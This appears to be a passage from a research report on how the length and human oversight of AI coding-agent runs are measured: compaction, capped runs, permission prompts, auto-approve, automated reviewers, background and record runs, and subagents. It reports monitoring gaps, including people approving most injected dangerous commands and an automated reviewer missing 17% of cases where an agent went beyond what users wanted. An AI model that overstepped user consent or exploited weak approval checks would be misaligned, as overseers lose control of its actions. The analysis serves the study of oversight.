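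These are session totals, and a session can fill the window through many short turns that the user follows closely. Zhu and colleagues used the logs of the 43 developers to record what came just before each compaction. They found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and 86.5% of compactions happened in the middle of the agent's loop, with no new user message.

Compactions that happened at random would fall in the middle of a loop nearly as often, because about 90% of all model calls in these logs came mid-loop. In Codex, the mid-loop shares of compactions and of model calls are both 91.9%. The finding shows that runs regularly continue through a compaction, but not that long runs usually cause compactions.

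In Claude Code, by contrast, only 63% of compactions happened in the middle of a loop, compared with about 88% of model calls. This may be because users often compact the history themselves before starting a new task.

Compaction occurred in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions. The researchers attribute the gap to Codex's shorter context length.

They inferred a compaction when the token count dropped by at least 64,000 from near the session's peak and did not quickly grow back. This rule misses compactions of small histories. At Copilot's median cut of 72.8%, a history of less than about 88,000 tokens would not shrink enough to count.

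### Restarting an agent that tries to stop

Compaction removes one reason for a run to end. Some harnesses also override the model's decision to stop. Cursor's "/goal" command gives the agent an objective to work towards until it is complete, whereas an ordinary message gives it a single job. A harness can keep the agent working by checking the work whenever the model replies without a tool call and sending another message if something is missing.

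When a harness sends an agent back to work after it tries to stop, the recorded run length depends on how the log labels the harness's messages. Suppose an agent tries to stop after 20 tool calls, the harness sends it back twice, and each new stretch also takes 20 calls. If the log labels the harness's messages as human, it records three turns of 20 calls. Otherwise, it records one turn of 60. In the second case, the product feature triples the tool calls per turn, although the model and the user's single request are the same.

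Such a feature gives the agent more independence, since nobody checks the work at the points where it would have stopped. But the longer run does not show that the model has become more persistent or capable. Cursor also has a "/loop" command that runs a prompt repeatedly, at intervals the agent can choose.

### Capped runs as censored data

If a 50-minute limit stops a run, the log shows 50 minutes, but the run would have lasted longer. Statisticians call such an observation censored because they know only that the true value lies beyond some point. The same problem arises in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive.

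Suppose ten runs would last 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 minutes without a cap, for a mean of 55 minutes. With a 50-minute cap, the five shortest runs finish and the other five stop at 50, so the recorded mean is (10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 5 × 50) / 10 = 40 minutes. If the vendor lifts the cap, the recorded mean rises 37.5%, from 40 to 55 minutes, with no change in the model or the users.

Simple corrections don't recover the true mean:

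| Treatment of the five capped runs | Estimated mean |
|---|---|
| Count them as finished at 50 minutes | 40 min |
| Leave them out | 30 min |
| Assume every run is equally likely to end in any minute | 80 min |
| True mean without the cap | 55 min |

Leaving out the capped runs makes the estimate worse, because they are the longest ones. The 80-minute estimate is the total recorded time of 400 minutes divided by the five runs that finished. This is the standard method if a run's chance of ending stays constant, but these runs become more likely to end as they go on. Any estimate of the runs' behavior after 50 minutes requires an assumption about it.

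Survival analysis uses the fact that each capped run lasted at least until the cap. Its most common tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, updates the estimated share of runs still going each time a run finishes. If n runs were still going just before that moment and d of them finished, it multiplies the share by 1 − d/n. In the example, the share falls by 10 percentage points every ten minutes and reaches 50% at 50 minutes, where the curve ends. We can conclude only that half the runs last longer than 50 minutes, by an unknown amount.

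The Kaplan-Meier method is more useful when limits vary between runs, as they do when users set their own budgets. Suppose five runs last 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 minutes, and a budget cut off the second and fourth. Two of the five recorded times, or 40%, are longer than 30 minutes, but the run cut off at 20 might also have passed 30. The method counts that run only up to 20 minutes. One of five runs finishes at 10 minutes, which leaves 80%. One of the remaining three finishes at 30 minutes, which leaves 80% × 2/3, or about 53%.

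An analyst can compare two periods with different caps by counting only the first 50 minutes of every run. The ten runs then average 40 minutes both before and after the vendor lifts the cap, which correctly shows no change.

Medians are less sensitive to caps than means. The true median of the ten runs is 55 minutes, and with the cap it is 50. If the cap affected fewer than half of the runs, the median would not change. Very high percentiles are the most sensitive. If 0.2% of turns would run past a 45-minute limit, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes, however long those turns would have lasted.

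Survival analysis assumes that a limit is unrelated to how much longer a run would have lasted. Spending budgets probably break this assumption, because an agent stuck retrying uses up its budget quickly and might otherwise have continued for hours. People also adapt to known limits. GitHub advises developers to split tasks that would take more than 59 minutes into smaller ones. Each smaller task then finishes normally, so the log contains no capped run, and no statistical method can detect from it that the limit shortened the runs.

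### Recording why a run stopped

A simpler remedy is to publish why runs stopped. For the ten runs, a vendor could report a mean of 40 minutes and add that the time limit stopped half of them. Readers would then know that the mean is too low, even without a corrected estimate. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code does not list usage limits among the events that end a turn, so readers cannot tell from its durations how often a limit ended one.

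Some products already record whether a limit ended a run. When a budget ends a test run in Docker's tool for building agents, the tool records which limit applied and how much the agent had spent, and keeps this separate from an ordinary stop. Mistral's cloud coding agent reports whether a session was completed, timed out or failed, according to the company's *Limits and lifecycle*. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a separate stop reason for limits and lets the developer continue the run with a higher budget. An analyst could then join the two parts to recover the run's full length.

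In scripted runs, Claude Code records a result type, which can be success or an error such as reaching the limit on round trips or spending. It also records a separate stop reason, but this describes only the model's last message, so analysts need the result type to tell whether a limit ended the run.

Claude Code's result type and stop reason can conflict. LinuxJedi, in *When the Docs Fall Short*, set a budget of one cent and asked Claude Code for a 2,000-word essay on bees. The run cost about eight cents. The result type correctly showed that the run had exceeded its budget, but the stop reason showed an ordinary end of turn, so an analyst who used only the stop reason would have counted the run as finished.

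## When the agent stops to ask

Limits stop a run whether or not a person needs to make a decision. Agents also pause when they need a person to answer, approve or correct something before continuing. Four kinds of pause are common, and they appear differently in logs.

| Pause | What causes it | Effect on the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The model lacks information | Ends it if the question is ordinary text; leaves it open if the model uses a question tool |
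| Request for confirmation | The model has a next step in mind but wants the person to agree | Same as for a question |
| Permission prompt | A harness rule about the action, whether or not the model has any doubt | Leaves it open |
| Interruption | The person stops the agent | Ends it, though a correction typed while the agent works may leave it open |

Permission prompts fall inside the turn because the person answers by approving or rejecting a call, not by sending a new message.

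Claude Code's plan mode combines two of these pauses. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude first researches the task and writes a plan without editing the source code. The harness then shows a menu with options to approve the plan or keep planning. A developer can approve the whole design of a change from that menu without typing a message, so a count of human messages would miss the most important decision in the session.

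### Why Claude stops

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code compared how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification with how often people interrupted it. The study covered 500,000 interactive sessions, which a Claude model had sorted by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more as tasks got harder, but Claude's stops increased faster and outnumbered interruptions on complex tasks.

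Anthropic's researchers think this suggests that Claude has some ability to recognize its own uncertainty. They add that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures.

Longer tasks could also produce the pattern without any such ability. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of asking a question at each action, however hard the task is. It would then ask at least one question in 4.9% of 5-action tasks and 11.4% of 12-action tasks, more than double the share. A rate per action would separate this effect from better judgment about when to ask, but the study's main text doesn't give one.

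A Claude model also grouped the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
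| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 46% of its stops, Claude offered the person a choice or asked for approval. In another 33%, it needed something it apparently couldn't get for itself, such as a password or a test result. An employer could remove many of those stops by giving the agent the credentials and access to the test system. That would lower the pause rate and let the agent reach more of the company's systems.

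### From approving to monitoring

In the same study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise agents. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, long stretches without human input and a rise in tool calls per turn don't necessarily mean that oversight has weakened.

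The researchers found a related pattern on the public API, where 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. They note that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper bounds, because the Claude model that labeled the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

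The Claude Code trends have several other possible explanations, two of which Anthropic raises in its footnotes. Manual approval was the default, so a user who wanted auto-approve from the first day but found the setting later would look like someone whose trust had grown. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Survivorship is also a problem. The curves cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual, and they may have preferred auto-approve all along.

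Suppose one in five new users always auto-approves and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it makes up 40% of the people who get there, and the published rise in auto-approval appears without anyone having learned to trust the agent. A factor of 2.7 is plausible, since people who never wait for a prompt can get through more sessions. Anthropic could check this by taking only the users who reached 750 sessions and measuring how often they auto-approved in their first 50.

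Longer turns could also explain the increase in interruptions. If experienced users' turns contain 1.8 times as many actions, a constant chance of interruption per action would raise the rate per turn from 5% to about 9%. New users can also stop the agent by rejecting a call at the permission prompt, so counting only interruptions makes them look less active than they are.

People also interrupt because the agent is slow or because they already have what they need, so many interruptions aren't supervision. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, the 32% of interruptions that supply context or corrections occur in about 3 of every 100 of their turns.

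Survey evidence on monitoring is mixed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners, of whom 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary and 52.3% check the result after it finishes. Both habits fit Anthropic's interpretation. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with closer checks. More autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with the use of more safeguards in none of 110. Their survey did not test whether these developers watched the run more closely, so some may have compensated that way.

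Some people probably move from approving to monitoring. The two curves alone can't show how many, because each could have risen for other reasons.

### Approving without reading

Removing approval prompts reduces oversight only slightly if people weren't reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

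A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and wanted, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 97% of them. To learn whether people read the prompts, someone has to insert a command they should reject.

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

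The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change it was making. Still, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when fatigue could hardly be the cause.

Practitioners describe similar habits. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who sometimes bypasses permissions complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

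Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't much more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing code after the run also can't undo everything the agent did during it. For example, a command that reads a secret file and sends its contents elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

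Anthropic describes the gradual rise in auto-approve as a steady accumulation of trust, but people also turn off prompts because they are tired of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, actions had run under automatic approval, and some users accepted that risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Logs can't show whether a user turned on auto-approve out of trust or to avoid the prompts.

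### Automated reviewers

In 2026, vendors began replacing many permission prompts with a second model that reviews the action. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March, made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, and later extended the default to every plan. Cursor's equivalent is the default for new users, according to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

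OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. An agent that needs to go beyond those limits has to ask for approval. With Auto-review, a separate agent sees the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and the proposed action, and approves or denies the request.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much automatic review reduces pauses, with an example from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask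 the user.

The number of stops for approval therefore fell from 720 to 3. If only those stops are counted, the agent went from about 14 actions between human decisions to more than 3,300, while the model, the tasks and the people stayed the same. No plausible change in trust or model capability would make runs 240 times longer overnight.

*Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," because the sandbox limits don't change. That is accurate for the sandbox, but under the manual setting a person would have decided on each of those 713 actions. Now nobody does, so the agent can have more effect without asking a person.

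*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) similarly reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The article appeared a week before auto mode became the default, so the users in the comparison had probably chosen it themselves, perhaps because they had long tasks to run. Some of the difference may therefore come from which users chose auto mode.

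Switching on auto mode can reduce clarifying questions, which the reviewer doesn't handle, as well as permission prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still stops when the prompt explicitly relies on Claude asking them.

Repeated denials by the reviewer appear differently in the two products' logs. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three consecutive denials or 20 in a session, which produces a permission prompt inside an open turn. Codex ends the turn with an interrupt after three consecutive denials or 10 in the last 50 reviews. An analyst who treats every interrupt as a human decision would conclude that someone had been watching the Codex run closely, when the harness had stopped it.

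How much oversight the change removes depends on how carefully users checked actions before. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. It did worse on real cases, where Anthropic's March version missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Usually the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for users who check each action carefully, but considers it a large improvement for those who would otherwise skip the checks. The survey answers suggest that many users fall between these groups.

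### What a falling pause rate can mean

Suppose a vendor reports that its agent stops for human input half as often as it did a year ago. At least four changes could produce that result.

| Change | Pauses that become rarer | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| People trust the agent more | Permission prompts, interruptions | The same users loosen their settings while the defaults stay fixed |
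| People write clearer requests | Clarifying questions | Questions fall with the same model and harness, mostly among practiced users |
| The vendor trains or instructs the model to ask less | Questions, requests for confirmation | A sudden drop for all users after an update |
| An automated reviewer replaces the person | Permission prompts | The number of reviewed actions holds steady, but people decide on fewer of them |

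Clearer requests alone probably can't explain a large fall in stops. In the February data, only 13% of Claude's stops were meant to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If every request became perfectly clear and nothing else changed, some of the stops that offer a choice of approaches would also disappear, but most stops would remain.

Vendors can raise or lower how often an agent stops to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but encourages it to ask less in auto mode. Neither is evidence of how much users trust the agent.

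Users also don't always want a lower pause rate. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to pause over ambiguity, compared with 40% of the rest.

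The right frequency also varies with the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistants can learn when each of four simulated users wants them to clarify, confirm or act alone. The researchers based the users on television characters, so the results are weak evidence about real people's preferences. However, the agents had trouble overriding their default habits even when they had the correct preference available. Any measured pause rate therefore partly reflects the model's habits, regardless of what the user would have chosen.

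A plain count of tool calls ignores whether a person approved them. Suppose an agent makes the same 40 calls in response to one message in two runs. A developer approves every call before it runs in the first, and has turned on auto-approve in the second. Both runs score 40 tool calls per turn. If approvals count as human input, the agent made one call per human decision in the first run and 40 in the second.

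That correction assumes that each approval is a real check, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that an approval may provide little protection. The table adds a third run, in which an automated reviewer examines the calls, and shows how likely each arrangement would be to stop one dangerous command among the 40 if the experiment's results held.

| Run of 40 calls | Tool calls per turn | Most calls between human inputs | Chance of stopping a dangerous command |
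|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each call | 40 | 1 | about 14% |
| An automated reviewer checks the calls | 40 | 40 | about 89% |
| Auto-approve with no reviewer | 40 | 40 | none, unless the model itself holds back |

Counting calls between human inputs separates the first run from the other two, but it rates the run with a reviewer and the run without one as equally unsupervised. It also makes the first run look the safest, although in this experiment the reviewer caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did.

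Claude Code's telemetry already records much of the data needed for a better measure. According to Anthropic, it logs the source of each permission decision, such as a standing configuration or a one-time choice by the user. A vendor could publish tool calls per turn, split by who or what allowed each call. The optional tracing that times permission waits could add a rough check on whether users read what they approve, since half a second is too short to read a long shell command.

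## Background and scheduled runs

In a background run, a person starts the agent and then does something else, so an agent that stops to ask a question may wait hours for an answer. The run still begins with a human message, which makes its turn easy to define. An event-triggered run begins without a human message. A schedule, a failed build, a security alert or a heartbeat (a periodic message that wakes some agents) can start it.

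Some runs would fall between these two kinds. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which summarizes a Wired report, OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex creates follow-up tasks for itself until the user puts it to sleep. A person would start such a run, but most of its tasks would start without a human message. The run's length would depend mainly on when somebody switched it off.

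### Dividing by messages that don't exist

A run that starts automatically adds tool calls but no human messages, so including it raises the average number of tool calls per message. Suppose a developer sends 20 messages in a week, which lead to 160 tool calls. A job that checks the code every night makes another 50 calls per run, or 350 in the week. The average is 8 calls per message if the analyst excludes the nightly job and 25.5 if the analyst includes its calls.

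| Treatment of the nightly job | Calculation | Tool calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 160 / 20 | 8.0 |
| Count each run as a turn | 510 / 27 | 18.9 |
| Count its tool calls but not its runs | 510 / 20 | 25.5 |

An analyst could instead count the nightly calls toward the message that set up the schedule, perhaps months earlier. That message's total would then grow by 350 tool calls every week for as long as the job ran, even if the job never did anything new.

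Only the first treatment in the table describes what happens after a typical message. The job's 50 calls per run belong in a separate figure.

### What starts GitHub's cloud agent

The best public record of background and event-triggered runs comes from GitHub's cloud agent platform. *AgentLogs* covers 635,886 runs in public code repositories between May 2025 and September 2026. *AgentLogs* calls each run a "session", but a session corresponds to what this field usually calls a turn, because each new request starts a new session. Almost all the runs used GitHub's Copilot agent.

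| What started the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| A comment on a pull request, such as one that mentions @copilot | 29.5% |
| A code review, or a request to review code or fix review feedback | 20.0% |
| A prompt typed on the web, on a phone, in an editor or at the command line | 19.2% |
| An assigned issue | 18.0% |
| GitHub's programming interface, Copilot chat or a connected service | 10.8% |
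| A failed workflow run (an automated job that, for example, builds and tests code) | 1.9% |
| A security, quality or coverage alert | 0.3% |
| Rare triggers, including schedules | 0.1% |

Most runs therefore began with a request from a person. If the last three rows involved no people, about 2.3% of runs had no human message. The share could be as high as 13%, because the connected services include Sentry, which reports software errors automatically, as well as Slack, where people type requests.

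The dataset probably understates how common event-triggered runs are elsewhere. It leaves out private repositories, where most companies keep their code, and agents that run on other vendors' servers.

Runs per day rose to about 3,000 in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September. Developers may have switched to other companies' cloud agents or moved their work to private repositories, so the fall does not show that background work became rarer. Changes in record-keeping can also affect the counts for a single platform. From November 24 to December 8, 2025, the platform logged 54,299 runs, of which 35,080 were requests for code review, a type that hardly appears at other times. The researchers think GitHub recorded those requests as agent runs only briefly, which would mean that a logging change nearly tripled the apparent activity for two weeks.

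### Steps, minutes and human exchanges

The runs in *AgentLogs* averaged 45.6 tool calls, compared with about 8 per turn for Copilot in Microsoft's code editors. Without setup and progress updates, the cloud average would still be about 39. People probably save larger jobs for the cloud agent, and its users can't easily steer it step by step, so the gap is weak evidence of how capable either agent is.

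*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* reports running times, which *AgentLogs* does not. It covers 7,581 pull requests that began when someone assigned an issue to the same agent between August and November 2025. First runs took a median of 35 iterations (rounds of reasoning and the actions that followed) and 14.9 minutes. Three quarters of them finished within 21.2 minutes, well under GitHub's 59-minute limit.

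In 58% of the pull requests, nobody sent the agent a further request. That figure combines three outcomes, which can be worked out from the study's counts:

| Pull requests with no further request to the agent | Share of all pull requests |
|---|---|
| Developers merged the change without adding code of their own | about 22% |
| Developers merged it after adding code of their own | about 14% |
| Nobody merged it | about 22% |

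Having no human messages can therefore mean that the agent did the job, that a person finished it, or that everyone gave up on it. In one case that the researchers read closely, Copilot edited 14 files. The developer closed the pull request without a comment and later solved the problem by editing two files.

In the other 42% of pull requests, the median number of exchanges was two and the maximum was 25. The average run fell from 41.1 iterations to 20.3 after the first request for changes, and later runs stayed near 19. More feedback therefore lowers the average run length. Two rounds of feedback bring it down from about 41 iterations to about 27, although the agent does nearly twice as much work in total.

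These figures come from popular repositories in late 2025, and newer models may behave differently. They are still much more representative of ordinary background work than the runs that vendors advertise.

### Record runs

Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which summarizes an article in The Verge, reports that Claude Opus 4 ran for seven hours in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran for 30 hours that September. The 30-hour run produced a workplace chat application. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, attributes the 30-hour figure to Anthropic.

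Writing the finished code would have taken only a small part of those 30 hours. If each line takes 10 tokens and the model generates 50 tokens per second, it could write 11,000 lines in about 37 minutes. The rest of the time must have gone to reading, reasoning, testing, rewriting or waiting.

OpenAI reported later in 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The Decoder pointed out that the company shared no details of these workloads, although OpenAI mentioned fixing test failures as one example. OpenAI gave more detail about a run of about 12 hours, in which Codex rewrote Bazel Diff, a tool that helps decide which parts of a program to rebuild, in another programming language.

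Cursor's longest runs lasted weeks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by the Cursor engineer Lin, describes how agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and more than three weeks moving part of Cursor's own code from one user-interface framework to another. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin, who started the browser project, puts its total for the week at 10 million tool calls across thousands of agents.

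In August 2026, Claude agents spent 11 days translating a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines. The company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a timeline of the run.

The vendors describe human involvement in these runs in very different ways.

| Run | Length | Human involvement | Reported by |
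|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chat application | 30 hours | "Minimal oversight" | Anthropic, through Nolan |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, internal evaluations | over 24 hours | Independent work | OpenAI |
| Codex, rewrite of Bazel Diff | about 12 hours | A "watchdog" agent checked the work against the requirements; people remain accountable for code that ships | OpenAI |
| Cursor, web browser | about a week | None after the start; people rewrote the instructions between runs | Lin |
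| Cursor, code migration | over three weeks | The result still needed careful review | Lin |
| Claude, Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Occasional comments on priorities and encouragement; people wrote the one-line statement of the goal | Anthropic |

Only the browser entry amounts to a count. That count is zero, and it covers one run at the end of a long series of experiments. Lin had to prompt an early version repeatedly to "keep going", and revised the instructions after seeing what each version built. One revision banned specific libraries because earlier agents had relied on outside code they could have written themselves.

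A strict count of human messages would divide the 11 days of the Fermat proof into several turns. The researcher told the agents, for example, to treat a particular mathematical object as a high priority. Such a comment changes what the agents work on next, though it supplies no mathematics. Anthropic also reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and that the effort succeeded after a change of harness.

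Cursor turned its research into a product in February 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* says that the agents propose a plan and wait for the user's approval before writing code, so the claim in *Long-running Agents in Research Preview* that they finish difficult work "without human intervention" can only apply after that approval. *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* lists testers' runs of 36 hours for a chat platform, 30 hours for a mobile app and 25 hours for reworking a login and permissions system.

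Long projects can also be mistaken for long runs. OpenAI describes how the software company Asana used Codex to remove an outdated testing system in about two weeks, a job the company had expected to take five years. Asana's engineers reviewed and approved each proposed change, so the two weeks measure the project's length, not how long Codex worked alone.

Someone may be awake and supervising an overnight run. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the Japanese company Rakuten, a manager named Kaji praises Claude Fable 5 for noticing its own mistakes before Kaji has to point them out at two or three in the morning.

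### Records and ordinary use

Record runs provide evidence about capability. The Fermat proof passed Lean's checks, so the agents demonstrably finished an enormous task with little guidance. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) interviewed Bill Chen, an OpenAI engineer, about the browser. Chen regards the length of task that a system can complete autonomously and coherently as a very good indicator of its intelligence. That argument depends on the system completing the task, and the browser was buggy and incomplete. A Cursor engineer told Goldman that he wouldn't yet give up Chrome for it.

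A record is much weaker evidence of how people normally use agents, because a vendor chooses it from an unknown number of attempts. The record can grow just because the vendor tries more often. If one run in 10,000 lasts more than a day, a company that starts 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of at least one such run, while a company that starts 50,000 has a chance of over 99%.

The conditions are also unusual. Cursor built a special harness for the browser project, and Anthropic used an internal research model and about six billion output tokens for the Fermat proof. Few customers could pay for either. A 30-hour run is about 120 times as long as the median first run in the Copilot study, and an 11-day run is more than 1,000 times as long.

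Clock time can also overstate how much an agent did during a long run. Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on real businesses, gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. In an earlier test, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol ran a Real Business*, an agent made 1,129 tool calls in 24 hours after a single prompt, or about one every 77 seconds.

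A single record can also distort a published average. If the browser project were one more run in *AgentLogs*, its 10 million tool calls would raise the mean from 45.6 to about 62, while the median would hardly move. (Counting each of the project's agents separately would give a different answer.)

### The runs that Anthropic's averages leave out

Vendors' averages can also be misleading because of what they leave out. The average of about 10 actions per prompt in Anthropic's June 2026 report excludes non-interactive use, which the company's researchers call "a substantial share of activity". They say that developing a framework for measuring it is a priority, but they don't give the share or say whether "activity" means sessions, tool calls or tokens.

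The exclusion makes sense for a study of how people and agents divide work, since a scheduled run has no person to divide it with. But the average then describes only runs in which somebody was available to reply. In some organizations, background work is a substantial share of the total. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026) attributes more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merged internally to cloud agents, though Cursor sells those agents and is probably an unusually heavy user.

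The direction of the bias depends on what the missing runs contain. The table counts each non-interactive run as one turn and combines it with Anthropic's average of 10.

| Non-interactive share of all turns | Average if those runs make 45 calls each | Average if they make 2 calls each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 6.0 |

Both assumptions have some support. GitHub's cloud runs average about 45 tool calls, while OpenClaw averages about two per input turn, and many of its input turns are heartbeats. A scheduled check that finds nothing to do is short, and a company may run thousands of them. Without data on the excluded runs, nobody can say whether 10 is too high or too low for Claude Code as a whole.

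Leaving out scheduled runs is more likely to distort trends than levels. Suppose a developer gives an agent ten tasks, nine that take 5 calls and one that takes 55, for an average of 10. The developer then moves the longest task to a nightly job. The interactive average falls to 5, although the agent does the same work and now does more of it with nobody present. If many users made this change at once, the published average would fall and people would appear to be delegating less.

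The same omission affects Anthropic's figures on who makes decisions. In the interactive sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Once a scheduled run starts, no person makes either kind of decision, though whoever wrote its instructions may have settled much of the plan in advance. Including scheduled runs would probably lower both percentages.

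## Counting work by subagents and parallel agents

An agent can pass parts of its job to subagents, each of which runs its own loop with its own history and sends back a report. Several subagents can run at once, so one human message can produce several hours of agent work within an hour. The measures covered so far then produce very different values for the same run.

Suppose a developer's message starts an agent that works for 10 minutes, launches four subagents that run in parallel for 30 minutes each, and then spends 5 minutes merging their results. The main agent makes 12 tool calls, one of which launches the subagents, and each subagent makes 40.

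### Total, elapsed and longest-chain counts

The elapsed count is the time on the clock, 10 + 30 + 5 = 45 minutes.

The total count adds up the work of every agent. That gives 10 + 4 × 30 + 5 = 135 minutes, or 2.25 agent-hours, and 12 + 4 × 40 = 172 tool calls.

The longest-chain count includes only calls that followed one another, which here means the main agent's 12 calls and one subagent's 40, or 52. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, give formulas for both tool-call counts. If the main agent makes m calls and the subagents it launches together make s₁ to sₙ calls:

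total = m + (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

longest chain = m + the largest of s₁ to sₙ

If the main agent launches several batches one after another, each batch adds its sum to the total and its largest value to the chain.

Either count can change without the other. Claude Code allows 20 subagents at once by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). With 20 subagents instead of four, the example's total would rise to 812 calls while the longest chain stayed at 52. If the four subagents instead made 100, 20, 20 and 20 calls, the total would still be 172, but the longest chain would grow to 112. The total measures how much work a person would have to check afterwards, while the longest chain measures how many steps in a row an early mistake can affect before anyone sees the result.

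Researchers also use these counts to calculate ratios of parallel work, but they differ on what to include. Wu, Liu and colleagues divide the total by the longest chain. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer screens, does the same but leaves out the main agent. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct groups of agents, uses one measure based on the number of subagents running and another based on time.

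| Ratio | Calculation for the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total calls over longest chain | 172 / 52 | 3.3 |
| The same, subagents only | 160 / 40 | 4.0 |
| Average number of subagents running, while any are | 4 for all 30 minutes | 4.0 |
| Summed model and tool time over clock time | 135 / 45 | 3.0 |

A high ratio does not show that the extra agents helped. Kimi, a Chinese developer of AI models, describes "spurious parallelism", in which a model launches many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. Kimi trained its K2.5 model to avoid this by rewarding subagents that finish their work. Early in training, it also rewarded the model just for launching subagents, because otherwise the model tended to do everything itself. The number of agents that start after a person's message therefore depends partly on how the vendor trained the model.

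### Whether an agent's instruction resets the count

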